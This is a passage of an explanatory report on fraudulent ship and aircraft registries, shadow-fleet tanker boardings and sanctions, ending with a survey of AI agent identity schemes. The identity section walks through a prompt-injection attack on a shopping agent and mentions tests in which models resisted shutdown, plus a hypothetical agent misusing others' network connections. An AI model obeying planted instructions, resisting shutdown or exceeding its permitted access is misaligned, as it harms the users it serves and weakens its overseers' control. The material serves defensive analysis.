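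GAO made 15 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them. By May 2025 it had carried out four. It had assessed the risk of fraud, judged how likely and how serious each risk was, written a strategy to address them, and made its registration files searchable by software. The searchable files are useful because details about trusts and company owners had been in scanned documents that nobody could readily analyse.

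The checks on applicants have improved less. In December 2022 the FAA introduced an online registration system that uses an outside service to verify applicants' information. But the system permanently keeps little of what they submit beyond a name, a physical address and a statement of citizenship. An investigator who doubts an entry two years later may have little more information than under the old system. GAO had not yet closed its recommendations on verifying eligibility, recording company owners and checking names against sanctions lists. It also wanted the FAA to raise its fees to cover the cost of verification.

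The GAO study assessed weaknesses in the register but did not estimate how many entries were fraudulent. Most owners are presumably who they claim to be, but the FAA has had few ways to identify any who are not.

Aircraft can also exploit a doubtful registration much faster than ships can. A tanker needs a flag that stays valid through weeks at sea and a port call, while an airliner on a delivery flight needs a registration for only a few hours. In 2025, several airliners reached Iran under disputed Madagascar registrations. By the time a registrar has investigated and cancelled the entry, the aircraft may be in a country that won't return it.

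### The weakest registrar

A shipowner whom one country refuses can apply to another, so the average quality of the world's registrars is a poor guide to how much protection they give. Suppose that a dishonest owner can apply to 20 registrars and that each detects 95 per cent of false applications. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 refuse is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

so the owner has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that accepts. If the registrars shared every refusal, and treated one as final, the owner would in effect have a single attempt and a 5 per cent chance.

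Real registrars fall somewhere between these figures. Their mistakes are not independent, since a good forgery may deceive several of them and a bad one may deceive none. They also differ in how careful they are. If one registrar checked nothing and ports recognised its entries, the other 19 registrars' checks would be irrelevant. Under the law of the sea, a port can't simply treat a country's registration as void because the country is lax.

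The only person who has to accept a fraudulent register is the official who checks the certificate. That official may have just a few minutes and no easy way to contact the flag state.

### What registrars can do

IMO has created a web page that collects governments' warnings about fraudulent registers, according to LISCR's summary of the April 2026 Legal Committee meeting. The page helps officials recognise known frauds but can't include a register that opened last week. A list of genuine registrars is more useful, because there are fewer than 200 countries to cover and they change registrars far less often than fraudsters change websites. IMO keeps such a list in its ship database, with contact details for the bodies each government has authorised. It works much like a browser's list of trusted certificate authorities, though it relies on governments to keep it current.

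IMO's *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026) encourage each flag state to provide a page on its official website where anyone can confirm a certificate. They also suggest adding security features such as QR codes to certificates, but a forger can print a code that leads to a fake website. OFAC describes many of these sites as sophisticated forgeries that may be recognisable only by a wrong web address. An official can more safely find the real site through IMO's list of contacts.

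The guidelines advise registrars handling a new application to check the ship's IMO number, builder, age and dimensions against independent records, and to obtain proof that its previous register has deleted it. During a provisional registration, registrars can instead accept a certificate showing who owns the ship and that it is free of debts. This helps an honest buyer who needs to sail at once, but for a time two countries may list the same ship.

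The guidelines also advise screening owners and managers against UN and "relevant national" sanctions lists before registration and regularly afterwards. LISCR notes that governments did not fully agree on the reference to national sanctions. A country that rejects US sanctions may register a tanker that the United States has blacklisted, and that registration would be valid.

Document checks would probably not have stopped the Smooth Sea 22, since its papers described a plausible new ship. According to Boling and colleagues, an inspector on board would have seen at once that the tanker was old. They accept that IMO can't investigate every application so thoroughly. They propose cheaper measures, including photographs of the ship from all sides, engine and hull numbers, and updated details at regular intervals. An owner using a false identity would then have to maintain it through every update.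 The scheme could also remove ships whose owners stopped replying, which would leave fewer abandoned identities for others to use.

Faster removal is useful when other registrars hear about it. Under the guidelines, flag states should notify the company that manages IMO numbers when they delete a ship for fraud, and should reply promptly when another country asks about a deletion. Otherwise the owner can take the ship to a registrar that doesn't know about the fraud.

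Removing a ship from a register can also hurt its crew. In 2025, shipowners abandoned crews in a record 409 new cases, often without the insurance that should have covered unpaid wages and the journey home. If a registrar deletes a ship while its crew is stranded on board, the sailors may find it harder to identify a government that will help them. The Legal Committee responded that a flag state remains responsible for obligations that arose before the deletion, but no flag state has such obligations if the flag was false from the start.

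## How enforcement responded at sea and in the air

A certificate from a fraudulent register may satisfy a hurried port official, but it doesn't protect a tanker from a navy. Foreign warships generally can't board a properly flagged ship on the high seas, but a false flag gives them a legal reason to do so. European countries have used this rule to stop and board tankers carrying Russian oil, though they have found it much harder to keep the ships.

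### The right to check a ship's flag

Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea normally gives a ship's flag state exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas. A foreign navy that wants to inspect a Panamanian tanker there generally needs Panama's permission.

Maritimes Crimes' *How stateless vessels challenge maritime order under UNCLOS?* (2026) quotes the exceptions in Article 110. A warship may board a foreign merchant ship without permission if there is "reasonable ground for suspecting" piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, or that the ship has no nationality. A ship under a false flag usually has no nationality. Under Article 92, other countries may also treat a ship as stateless if its owner switches between two real flags as it suits him.

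A ship flying a false flag lacks the protection that real registration gives. A foreign navy that suspects a tanker registered in Cameroon has to take the matter up with Cameroon, but if the registration certificate is forged, any navy that meets the tanker may inspect it.

The boarding party checks the ship's documents first and may examine the ship further if suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owner is entitled to compensation for any loss. Navies therefore have good reason to look up the ship's IMO record and ask the supposed flag state before boarding.

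### The Smyrtos

The Smyrtos was built in 2009 and belonged to an established shipping group until February 2025. The Maritime Executive's *UK Court Holds Captain of Shadow Fleet Tanker for Trial* reports that the buyer appeared to be a front company in the Seychelles, which later sold the tanker to a Hong Kong company. The tanker claimed the flag of Gambia, then Cameroon. The EU sanctioned it in July 2025, and Britain did the same that October. From May 2026, shipping data listed its flag as unknown.

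On 5 June 2026 the Smyrtos left the Russian port of Ust-Luga carrying crude oil, with Port Said in Egypt as its declared destination. Royal Marines and National Crime Agency officers boarded it in the English Channel in the early hours of 14 June. Warships, helicopters and a patrol aircraft supported the operation, which took about six hours. The planners expected armed opposition, according to The Maritime Executive. The UK government's *UK forces intercept Russian shadow fleet vessel for the first time* describes the operation as the first of its kind to be led by Britain.

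Accounts differ on where the boarding happened. The Maritime Executive put it in British territorial waters, and Reuters' *British forces intercept Russian shadow fleet oil tanker* (2026) reported that the Defence Ministry's statement also mentioned enforcement there. Duane Morris' *UK* (2026), a law firm's note, places the ship in international waters. That seems more likely, because the government cited Article 110, which applies outside territorial waters. The marines may have boarded the tanker in international waters and then brought it into British territorial waters, where officials have wider powers.

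Once the tanker was at anchor off the south coast, the Transport Secretary announced an order forbidding it to leave. Police arrested the captain, a 38-year-old Indian citizen, within a day of the boarding. Prosecutors told the court that the ship had no legitimate flag, but the captain is charged with transporting certain oil products by sea "to and between third countries", contrary to Britain's Russia sanctions regulations (Khanna, 2026, *Indian Captain Ajay Pant's Sanctions Case Hearing Concludes In London*). The maximum sentence is ten years, and he has pleaded not guilty. A three-day hearing ended on 13 November, and a court order forbids reporting what was said there. The court planned further hearings for December and January.

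The captain's lawyers said in June that he was an employee who had no choice about the route or the cargo. Whether or not that is a defence in law, the police could arrest him, and his case shows that enforcement falls on the captain when the owner is out of reach. Whoever chose the cargo was probably in another country.

The tanker was still in Weymouth Bay in early December with all 113,404.5 tonnes of crude on board, according to *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* (Schuler, 2026). The cargo was reportedly worth about £30 million when the marines boarded. The government says the owners are responsible for maintenance and the crew's wages, but it had not discussed moving the ship with them and has not said who would pay to unload the oil. Local people worry about a spill in a winter storm. As of 11 November, Britain had not intercepted another tanker under its expanded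 boarding powers, which may be partly because it has not resolved what to do with this one.

### The Soufia 1

The Soufia 1, a tanker built in 2003, has been renamed eight times. IMO's database marks its current flag and its previous two, Mali and Eswatini, as false, according to FleetLeaks' *European Force Boards Russian 'Shadow Fleet' Tanker Off Oman* (2026). The tanker had been circling in the Arabian Sea since 28 October.

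On 1 December 2026, Spanish special forces from the frigate Santa María boarded the tanker about 130 kilometres south of Oman. It was the first flag check by Operation Atalanta, an EU naval force in the western Indian Ocean. According to EUNAVFOR's own account, *FLAG VERIFICATION BOARDING CONDUCTED BY OPERATION ATALANTA FORCES*, the force had already gathered information about the ship from maritime authorities and industry. The master agreed to the visit, and the team inspected and photographed the ship's documents. The ship had 24 crew and no cargo. After further consultation, the force confirmed that the tanker had no flag.

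The tanker then continued its voyage. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) points out that Article 110 lets a navy verify a ship's nationality but does not automatically let it seize the ship for breaking sanctions.

Article 105 of the convention allows any state to seize a pirate ship on the high seas and its courts to decide the penalties. No article gives states the same powers over a ship without nationality, and lawyers disagree about what a state may do to one. Some argue that any state may police the ship as if it were its own, since there is no flag state to object. The United States takes roughly this position in its law on drug smuggling at sea. Others argue that a state needs some further basis, such as a law that makes the ship's conduct an offence and applies to people with no connection to that state.

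Even on the first view, whoever stops a ship needs the authority to hold it and a court to bring the case to. The Soufia 1 was empty and thousands of kilometres from the nearest EU court. The Smyrtos was full of Russian oil and close to the English coast, and the police officers who boarded it came from a country whose sanctions law covers carrying that oil. The public evidence that the ship had no flag was stronger for the Soufia 1 than for the Smyrtos, so the different outcomes had little to do with how well anyone had identified the ships.

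EUNAVFOR says that such a boarding may also lead to sanctions, where the law justifies them, and a warning to the ship's destination port. The EU had already sanctioned the Soufia 1, so the warning was probably more useful, provided that the port was willing to act on it.

### Other boardings in 2026

The Mediterranean boardings followed the same pattern. The Maritime Executive's *EU Forces Stop Sixth Tanker in the Mediterranean for Inspection* reports that another EU naval force, Operation Irini, stopped six tankers for flag checks between the extension of its mandate early in the year and 30 August, when it boarded the Sun. The same outlet's *EU Inspects Sanctioned Tanker as It Increases Pressure on Shadow Fleet*, about the July boarding of the South Star, calls this a "stop and release" strategy.

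The boarding of the tanker Toa Payoh on 2 August shows how little such a stop can hurt the owner. The master refused to halt for a check, so an Italian frigate southwest of Sicily sent a boarding team by helicopter, which gathered evidence and left. The tanker claimed to be Cameroonian although Cameroon had closed its international register, and it had earlier falsely claimed the flags of Madagascar and Guinea. By the next morning it was off Libya, on its way to the Turkish Straits. An official told Reuters that the EU force has no authority to detain such tankers, according to The Maritime Executive's *Italian Forces Board Falsely-Flagged Shadow Fleet Tanker*.

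National governments can go further. European countries seized more than a dozen suspected shadow fleet tankers between January and early December 2026, and France boarded six within a year, according to gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026). But many of the intercepted ships sailed again once the courts had dealt with their irregular paperwork.

Few captains had received serious punishment by June, when The Maritime Executive summarised the cases. France had sentenced one captain in his absence and let others go with fines. Sweden was still holding one captain but had released others because it was hard to prove they knew their papers were false. A captain who joins a ship with a certificate on display may well believe it is genuine, especially if he has seen ports accept it.

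On 4 December, officials from around 40 countries met in Paris, and more than 20 agreed to coordinate more boardings and inspections. Their statement creates no new power to seize a ship.

### Sanctions lists and refused services

Authorities board at most a few dozen ships a year, while sanctions lists cover hundreds and depend on the IMO number to identify each one.

Britain has listed 655 vessels of Russia's shadow fleet and the EU 677, with some vessels on both lists, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*. In Paris, Britain's Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband, gave a rounder figure of at least 600, according to ABC News' *European leaders meet in Paris to take aim at Russia's shadow fleet* (2026). In November the European Commission proposed adding more than 70 tankers to the EU's list. All 27 member states must agree, and ministers hoped to settle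 this by mid-December.

The EU bars a listed ship from its ports and forbids European companies to insure, finance or refuel it. Ports ask for proof of insurance against oil spills, insurers ask for a certificate from a classification society, and banks ask for both before they handle a payment, so a tanker that loses one of these may soon lose the others.

Governments also ask these companies to check ships that are not yet on any list. In 2020 three US agencies, including the Treasury and the Coast Guard, published guidance that treats a switched-off or manipulated AIS signal as a warning sign. The agencies advise insurers, banks and others to review a ship's AIS history and ask about gaps, though they accept that some gaps have innocent causes. A gap can justify little more than these inquiries. An insurer can decline the business if the owner gives a poor account of where the ship was,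 but a prosecutor would need to prove what happened.

Ports can act even when no sanctions apply. Under port state control, inspectors board visiting ships and can detain unsafe ones, whatever their flag. Ports share their findings, so a detention in Britain can affect a ship elsewhere, as the government explains in Westminster Brief's *Draft Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026*.

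These measures work only on owners who need what is being refused. The Smyrtos was carrying Russian oil to Egypt and did not need to call at a European port. Owners can also buy insurance in Russia, which is why the Commission wants to ban ships with Russian insurance. Some of the countries that met in Paris plan instead to require ships passing through their territorial waters to report their insurance, which would at least let coastal states know whether anyone would pay for a spill.

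Sanctions lists can also make a ship easier to board. A respectable registrar may delete a ship once it is listed, and the owner must then quickly find another flag. The Smyrtos changed flag several times after Britain listed it, according to BBC reporting that Duane Morris cites. If the new flag is false, Article 110 applies. Western governments went to Paris intending to press flag states to remove more of these ships, which would open more of them to inspection. Removing them would also leave more old tankers at sea with no government responsible for their condition, at least until they found a new flag.

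### Fewer false flags, more Russian ones

In September 2026 the analysis company Windward reported that no tanker under a false flag had loaded Russian oil for about two months. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026) takes this finding second-hand from EADaily, a Russian news site, and neither explains how Windward decided which flags were false. The finding fits CREA's count of falsely flagged ships in Russia's fleet, which fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026. Both can be right if the remaining ships were idle or carrying something other than Russian oil.

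The seizure of the Smyrtos can't explain the whole decline, more than half of which came before the end of June. France and others were already boarding tankers. Registrars were also becoming stricter. Once a country like Cameroon suspends registrations, it is easier to disprove a ship's claim to have just joined its register.

Still, a rough calculation shows why an owner might have wanted a better flag in 2026. Take a dozen seizures as the year's total. Spread over the 677 ships on the EU's list, the risk to each was small:

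12 / 677 ≈ 1.8 per cent

But almost all the seizures were of tankers whose flags were in doubt, according to FleetLeaks. If they all fell on the falsely flagged ships that CREA counted, the risk was between

12 / 101 ≈ 12 per cent and 12 / 45 ≈ 27 per cent

These percentages are rough, because the periods don't match exactly and many of the seized ships later sailed again. But they suggest that enforcement was strict enough to matter to the owners it targeted.

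Many of those owners went to the Russian register, which even Russian owners had avoided because it costs more. But no navy can dismiss its flag as false. Stopping a Russian-registered tanker on the high seas would generally require Russia's consent, and the Russian navy has begun escorting some of these ships. Windward also noticed that sanctioned tankers from the Baltic were passing north of Britain or taking the Arctic route, while Russian-flagged and unsanctioned ships still used the Channel.

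The boardings both deterred ships from sailing without a valid flag and pushed them onto the Russian register. European governments wanted fewer ships of no nationality along their coasts and seem to have got them. A Russian flag also gives a coastal state a government to complain to, rather than just a website. But the change did little directly to reduce Russia's oil trade, because tankers without a valid flag made up no more than about 5 per cent of the fleet. The boardings also reduced the number of ships that could legally be boarded, because Article 110 no longer covered those that moved to the Russian register.

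IMO's worldwide count of false flags kept rising while they were disappearing from Russian ports. Even allowing for better reporting, the boardings seem to have changed the behaviour only of owners who had to sail past Europe.

### What happened to the oil

The best evidence that sanctions reduce oil shipments comes from Britain's Foreign Office, which says that tankers loaded 28 per cent less oil in the year after Britain sanctioned them. It also says that about 200 shadow fleet ships have stopped trading or had to anchor because of sanctions by Britain and its partners. That is at most about 30 per cent of all sanctioned ships, since the EU's list alone has 677.

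Both figures come from the government that imposed the sanctions, and neither measures Russia's exports. If a listed tanker loads 28 per cent less oil, another tanker may load the difference. Tankers also tend to work less as they age, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. The Foreign Office would need to compare the listed tankers with similar unlisted ones to show how much of the fall the sanctions caused.

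Critics cite CREA's finding, reported by Schuler, that sanctioned tankers carried 69 per cent of Russia's seaborne crude exports in October. The figure proves that listed ships can keep working, but it also depends on how many ships governments have listed. If the EU added 70 busy tankers to its list and none of them changed its behaviour, the share would rise and sanctions would seem to have become less effective.

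Russia's total exports and the price it gets for them would be a fairer test, though Ukrainian attacks on ports and refineries also affect those. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, expects Russia to earn between $112 billion and $174 billion from oil in 2027, depending on what Western governments do. He has an interest in persuading them to do more, but even $112 billion would be a very large trade.

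Sanctions and boardings have clearly raised costs. A tanker earns less per voyage when it takes a longer route and pays more for its flag, and it earns nothing while at anchor.

### Aircraft

Aircraft are easier to check than ships because they have to land. A tanker can stay at sea for months, as the Soufia 1 nearly did, and transfer its cargo to another ship without entering a port. An airliner lands within a day at an airport with officials, and the Chicago Convention allows them to search a foreign aircraft on arrival or departure and inspect its papers. A country also controls the airspace above its territory, so it can refuse an aircraft permission to cross, and can order it to land if it enters without permission.

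Under US federal law, a person who knowingly displays a false registration mark on a private aircraft, or obtains a registration by lying, faces up to three years in prison. The government can also seize the aircraft.

Governments have also refused service to whole fleets. In February 2022 the EU closed its airspace and airports to aircraft registered in Russia or under Russian control. Many of Russia's airliners belonged to foreign leasing companies and were on Bermuda's register. Bermuda suspended their airworthiness certificates in March. Russia then added hundreds of leased aircraft to its own register, many while Bermuda still listed them, although an aircraft can be validly registered in only one country. The US Commerce Department published a list of individual aircraft, identified by their registration marks, and warned companies anywhere in the world that refuelling or repairing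 them could break American export rules.

As with the tankers, Russian registration kept the aircraft in use, but it helped less abroad because an airliner has to park at its destination, within reach of the local courts, whereas a Russian-flagged tanker can sail past a hostile coast. In June 2022 a court in Sri Lanka held an Aeroflot airliner in Colombo for several days in a dispute with an Irish leasing company. Afterwards, Russian airlines had to choose destinations partly by whether local authorities were likely to let the aircraft leave.

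## What an AI agent's identifier refers to and how it can be checked

An IMO number refers to a ship's hull. Owners can rename the ship, repaint it or move it to another flag, and a surveyor can still read the number on the hull. The hull is in only one place at a time, and nobody can copy it overnight. An AI agent's number has no such physical object to refer to. The same model may be running in millions of conversations at once, one agent may start dozens of others, and most of them may have stopped running by the time anybody investigates.

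*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses an invented case set in 2030 to show why AI agents are hard to count. Someone lets an assistant, a version of Claude, speed up a slow home internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on a GPT model and sends out a group of small, cheap Qwen agents, while the household's Alexa coordinates. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. The Qwen agents no longer exist. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved part of the arrangement, and nobody admits to running that agent. The story could contain one AI actor or several dozen, depending on what counts as an agent.

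### Five things an identifier could name

The simplest thing an agent's identifier could refer to is its model, the trained system that produces the text. A shop that knows the model can look for weaknesses common to agents that run on it, much as an inspector who knows that an aircraft is a Boeing 747 knows which faults to look for. But an honest customer's agent and a fraudster's may run on the same model.

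Chan and colleagues chose the instance instead, meaning one running AI system with its own user and history, or in practice roughly one chat session. Two instances of the same model can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions, or because one has malfunctioned or been hijacked by an attacker. An instance's identifier works more like an aircraft's registration mark, which leads to that one aircraft's maintenance and incident records.

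An identifier could also name the deployer's service, such as ChatGPT, which may run on different models at different times. A shop would then know where to complain, but not which of the service's many users sent the agent.

In cryptographic schemes, an identifier refers to whoever holds a private key, because that is all a signature can identify. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that someone could register a valid identifier, build a good reputation and then secretly swap the model behind it without invalidating the signatures.

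Finally, an identifier could name the principal. The appeals court in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity came close to this approach when it treated the assistant as the user's tool. A principal can pay for damage, which a model can't. But one company may run hundreds of agents, and the company's name alone doesn't show which one went wrong.

### Four hard cases

The table shows whether an agent would keep its identifier in four situations. The row for instances follows Chan and colleagues' suggestions, and the other rows use the same test.

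| Identifier names | Reloaded chat | Regenerated answer that creates two branches | Fine-tuned model | Agent that starts sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same | Same for both | New | Same if they use the same model |
| Instance | Same | New for each branch | New | New for each |
| Deployer's service | Same | Same for both | Usually the same | Different if they use other deployers |
| Key holder | Same if the key is | Same if both can use the key | Same if the key is | Depends on whether they get their own keys |
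| Principal | Same | Same for both | Same | Same |

Chan and colleagues would let a reloaded chat keep its identifier, because earlier incidents and instructions still help to explain how it behaves. A user who dislikes an answer can ask for another and, if the software allows it, continue the conversation from both. Each of these branches would get a new identifier linked to the chat they split from. What happens in one branch after the split doesn't affect the other, so a complaint about one is little evidence of how the other behaves. A fine-tuned model, which somebody has trained further on extra examples, would also get a new identifier linked to the original, since the training can change its behaviour.

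Links between IDs matter most when an agent starts sub-agents. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent starts several sub-agents through different deployers to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each caller's ID with the record of the call, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the callers through their internet addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time.

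Links between identifiers depend on deployers noticing when a new instance forms. A user who copies an old conversation into a new chat gets an identifier with no link to the old one. If a user's own program combines answers from two deployers' systems, neither deployer can see the result. Deployers could look for similarities in what a user types, but Chan and colleagues think this may be too invasive except where the stakes are high.

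No row of the table suits everyone, because someone investigating a malfunction needs to identify the instance, while someone seeking compensation needs to identify the principal. Chan and colleagues' design combines levels, with one part of the identifier for the system and another for the instance. The design also attaches other information to the identifier, such as a record of incidents and the system card, which is the developer's published account of the system and its tests.

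### A company as the unit

Arbel and colleagues argue that even a perfect link from every agent to a human would not be enough. They call that link thin identity and compare it to a bank's duty to know its customers. Agents make many decisions that no human reviews, and punishing an owner who could not have prevented the harm deters nobody. They conclude that the law will also need to influence agents directly, for instance by confiscating money that an agent needs for its task. Courts would then need what they call thick identity, a way to identify the thing that has the goals.

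The example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, shows why punishment may not deter copies of an AI agent. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishment never deters Betty. If each twin is content as long as either succeeds, punishing only one is useless, and the law has to punish both. Copies of an AI agent might resemble the twins in either case, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

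Arbel and colleagues suggest that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. They cite tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted being shut down resisted more often when told that the computer held the only copy of them. This evidence is weak because the same message warned the models that they would never run again, which might have caused the increase by itself.

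The proposed algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, would avoid the need to count agents. It would be a company that humans own and AI systems run, and it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI system could act for the company only by presenting a digital certificate. The company would be responsible for everything done with that certificate, and could not argue in court that a sub-agent had exceeded its orders.

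Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to follow from the agents' incentives. An agent in charge of an A-corp needs the company's money and computing power to achieve its goals, so it will probably give wide powers only to agents that share those goals. It will sometimes misjudge other agents, but companies whose agents work against each other should run out of money and disappear.

The proposal includes a national registry of A-corps, their owners and their public keys. The registry could also list what each key may do. For example, one agent might be able to commit its company to at most $10,000, in a single market, until a fixed date. Another company's software would check the agent's signature against the registry in a fraction of a second and reject any deal above the limit. It is often harder to find out what a human employee has been authorised to do.

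The registry is the more convincing half of the proposal because browsers already check billions of certificates a day in much the same way. The theory about goals is untested. It relies on bankruptcy to remove badly run companies, and bankruptcy may come too late for the people those companies have harmed.

Another weakness is that Arbel and colleagues would give the owners of A-corps limited liability, so an owner could put each agent in its own company, as shipowners do with tankers. Their proposal would require owners to identify themselves and would let courts reach an owner's own assets if the company had too little money. They also expect the cost of registration to discourage people from creating a company for every agent. These safeguards would fail if the registrar accepted owners' statements without checking them, as the FAA largely did with aircraft.

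Identification by A-corp and by instance can be combined. An A-corp would give each instance its own token, so an investigator could trace an action from the token to the company and then to its owner.

### When to trust an identifier

Chan and colleagues list conditions that must hold before a relying party can trust an agent's ID. Three of them concern how the ID gets from its author, usually the deployer, to the relying party, and a different attack can break each one.

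| Condition | Threat | Existing defence | Rough equivalent at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ID that arrives is the one the author created | Tampering: an attacker changes it on the way | Encrypted connection | An altered certificate |
| The named author really created it | ID spoofing: an attacker writes an ID and claims that it came from the author | Digital signature | A certificate forged in a real registrar's name |
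| The ID belongs to the agent presenting it | Instance spoofing: an attacker uses a genuine ID for another agent | A cryptographic tie between the ID and each message | The Subblic's use of the Hai Zhou 168's identity |

An attacker can copy a signed ID along with its signature, so preventing instance spoofing also requires tying the ID to what the agent is sending. Chan and colleagues suggest modeling this on C2PA, a standard that attaches signed information about origin to images and other content.

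The remaining condition is that the relying party trusts the author, which cryptography cannot ensure. Even a trusted author may link to out-of-date information. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card. Chan and colleagues suggest regular audits. They also warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, because an attacker might pass off an agent as somebody else's. The innocent user would be like a motorist whose number plate has been cloned, but might know less about how to prove that the agent wasn't theirs.

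### Buying a laptop

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a laptop purchase to show where identity checks are needed. A customer's agent finds a shop's agent, each verifies the other, and the customer's agent pays within its limits. For example, the customer might allow it to spend up to £900, at one particular shop, by Friday.

The customer approves the purchase through a service that the shop trusts, perhaps a bank. The service issues a signed credential containing the agent's public key and the limits: one laptop, £900, this shop, until Friday. The credential is good evidence that the service recorded an approval, but it doesn't prove that the customer gave it, because somebody else might have been using the customer's phone. Lin and colleagues would add a biometric check of the user. Beyer (2026), in *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation,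 and Provenance*, complains more broadly that existing identity systems authenticate software without a durable link to the human who authorised it.

The agent should also check the shop's certificate, or it may pay an impostor. The shop then sends the agent a random, single-use number. The agent includes the number in its order and signs the whole message, so that the shop can reject the order if someone records it and sends it again.

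*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sequence for the checks that follow, from the signature to the expiry date. A shop would also need to check the scope of the agent's authority and whether anyone had revoked it.

| Check | What a valid result shows | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and random number | Someone with access to the agent's key has just signed this order | That it was the agent and not a thief or malware |
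| Issuer | A service on the shop's trusted list issued the credential | That the service checked the customer carefully |
| Subject | The credential belongs to the key that signed the order | That the same model is still using the key |
| Scope | An £870 laptop is within the limits | That the customer would want this laptop |
| Expiry | Friday has not passed | That the customer still wants to buy |
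| Revocation | The issuer had not cancelled the credential when the shop asked | That nobody has stolen the key without the issuer knowing |

Now suppose the agent reads reviews before it orders, and one web page contains hidden instructions to choose an overpriced laptop, an attack called prompt injection. The agent signs an order for that laptop, at £870, on Thursday. Every check in the table succeeds, because the right agent is using the right key within its authority.

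Keeping the key in a special chip would not help, because a compromised agent or computer can still use its own protected key, as Drake (2026) acknowledges in *Agent Identity Registry System*, a proposal for hardware-backed agent identities. The credential's limits do help, since they stop the attacker from making the agent spend more than £900 or buy from another shop.

To detect the hijacking itself, someone has to examine what the agent has read. Chan and colleagues describe a trusted third party that searches the agent's history for prompt injections and, if it finds none, adds a certificate to the ID. But the third party then sees everything the customer told the agent.

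A credential issued last month can't show an agent's present condition, so Xu and colleagues propose a different live check. The relying party gives the agent a small new task that requires certain tools. It can also compare its own short fingerprint of the conversation with the agent's. These checks can reveal that an agent is offline, is overloaded or has lost track of the conversation, but they are a poor defence against hijacking. If the malicious text is in the shared conversation, both fingerprints cover it and still match. If the agent read the text elsewhere, the fingerprints don't cover it.

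Under Drake's proposal, an access token issued before someone disables the agent's key may keep working until it expires. If a token lasts ten minutes and the customer disables the key after two, a shop that doesn't check with the issuer could accept the token for another eight. Checking every time closes this gap, but then no purchase can go ahead while the issuer is offline, and the issuer learns where the customer shops. Drake recommends short token lifetimes for important uses, with a fresh check where even a short delay is unacceptable.

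An agent may also pass on part of its authority. In Arbel and colleagues' example, the main agent gives one copy permission to inspect network settings but not change them, and lets another buy things for up to $100. The bank and other companies can check each token without working out how many agents there are.

Separate limits can still add up to more than the customer intended. If the laptop buyer's agent gave ten sub-agents a £900 token each, every order could be within its limit and the customer could owe £9,000. A shop that sees only one of the orders can't notice the overspending, so the issuer or the bank would have to keep a running total.

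### The technical options in late 2026

The main technologies each cover part of such a purchase.

| Technology | What a valid check identifies | Best suited to | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web requests (Web Bot Auth) | The operator of the agent | Recognising agents that visit a website | Doesn't show what the customer authorised |
| Delegated tokens (OAuth) | Software that an account holder has approved | Giving limited access to an account | Hard to follow across several services and sub-agents |
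| Decentralised identifiers (AgentDID) | The holder of a key | Agents that move between platforms | Depends on the issuers of the credentials |
| Organisational credentials (vLEI) | A legal entity or someone acting for it | Business purchases | Doesn't identify private customers |
| Hardware-bound keys (Drake's proposal) | A key protected by a device | Making a key hard to copy | Doesn't show what the software is doing |

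The Web Bot Auth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is building on a 2024 standard for signing web requests. An operator publishes a public key at its own web address and its agent signs each request, so a website can fetch the key and check the signature. Unlike a user-agent string, the signature is hard for an impostor to copy. Signatures would let Amazon reliably recognise Perplexity's assistant or Meta's Muse, but only if those companies chose to sign their requests, which Perplexity had reason not to do.

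OAuth, already common on the web, lets customers give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. A bank could issue an agent a token that lets it read balances but not move money. Anyone with a copy of an ordinary token can use it. Drake's proposal ties each token to a key, so a thief would need both the token and the key.

Xu and colleagues object that OAuth and similar systems were designed for people and fixed machines, and for settings with central control and long sessions. An agent may exist for a few seconds and deal with several companies in that time. OAuth can limit what one program does at one service, but it is harder to use when that program passes the job to another agent elsewhere.

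Decentralised identifiers don't need a central registrar. In AgentDID, the person or organisation that controls an agent creates two key pairs and records the agent's identifier on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain. The agent uses one private key for everyday signatures, and the controller keeps the other for changing the identity record, so someone who steals the agent's key can't take over the identity. In tests on a trial version of the Ethereum blockchain, delays lasted seconds and fees were under a dollar.

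Identifier systems without a central registrar still require trust. Anyone can create a decentralised identifier, so a shop learns little from one until an issuer the shop trusts vouches for the agent. Xu and colleagues' security proof assumes that issuers do their job correctly, so it doesn't cover the failure that lets tankers obtain flags from fraudulent registers.

The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI) is a signed digital version of the 20-character code that identifies companies in financial markets. It can also show that a particular person holds a role in a company. A company could use its vLEI to vouch for its AI purchasing agent. But the vLEI may belong to a shell company, as many registered owners of tankers are, so someone checking it may still not know who controls the company.

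Some researchers want to identify the software as well as the key. Lin and colleagues use a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's program as its identifier, and the agent proves it is running that program without revealing the code. This should expose a substituted program, though a legitimate update would also change the fingerprint. Ramil and colleagues combine a fingerprint of the model with a record of its behaviour, its keys and its owner's authorisation. If somebody swaps the model, the agent's behaviour should stop matching the record, unless the replacement does equally well on whatever the system measures. Neither fingerprint would reveal a prompt injection, because that changes only what the program reads.

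### Keys held in hardware

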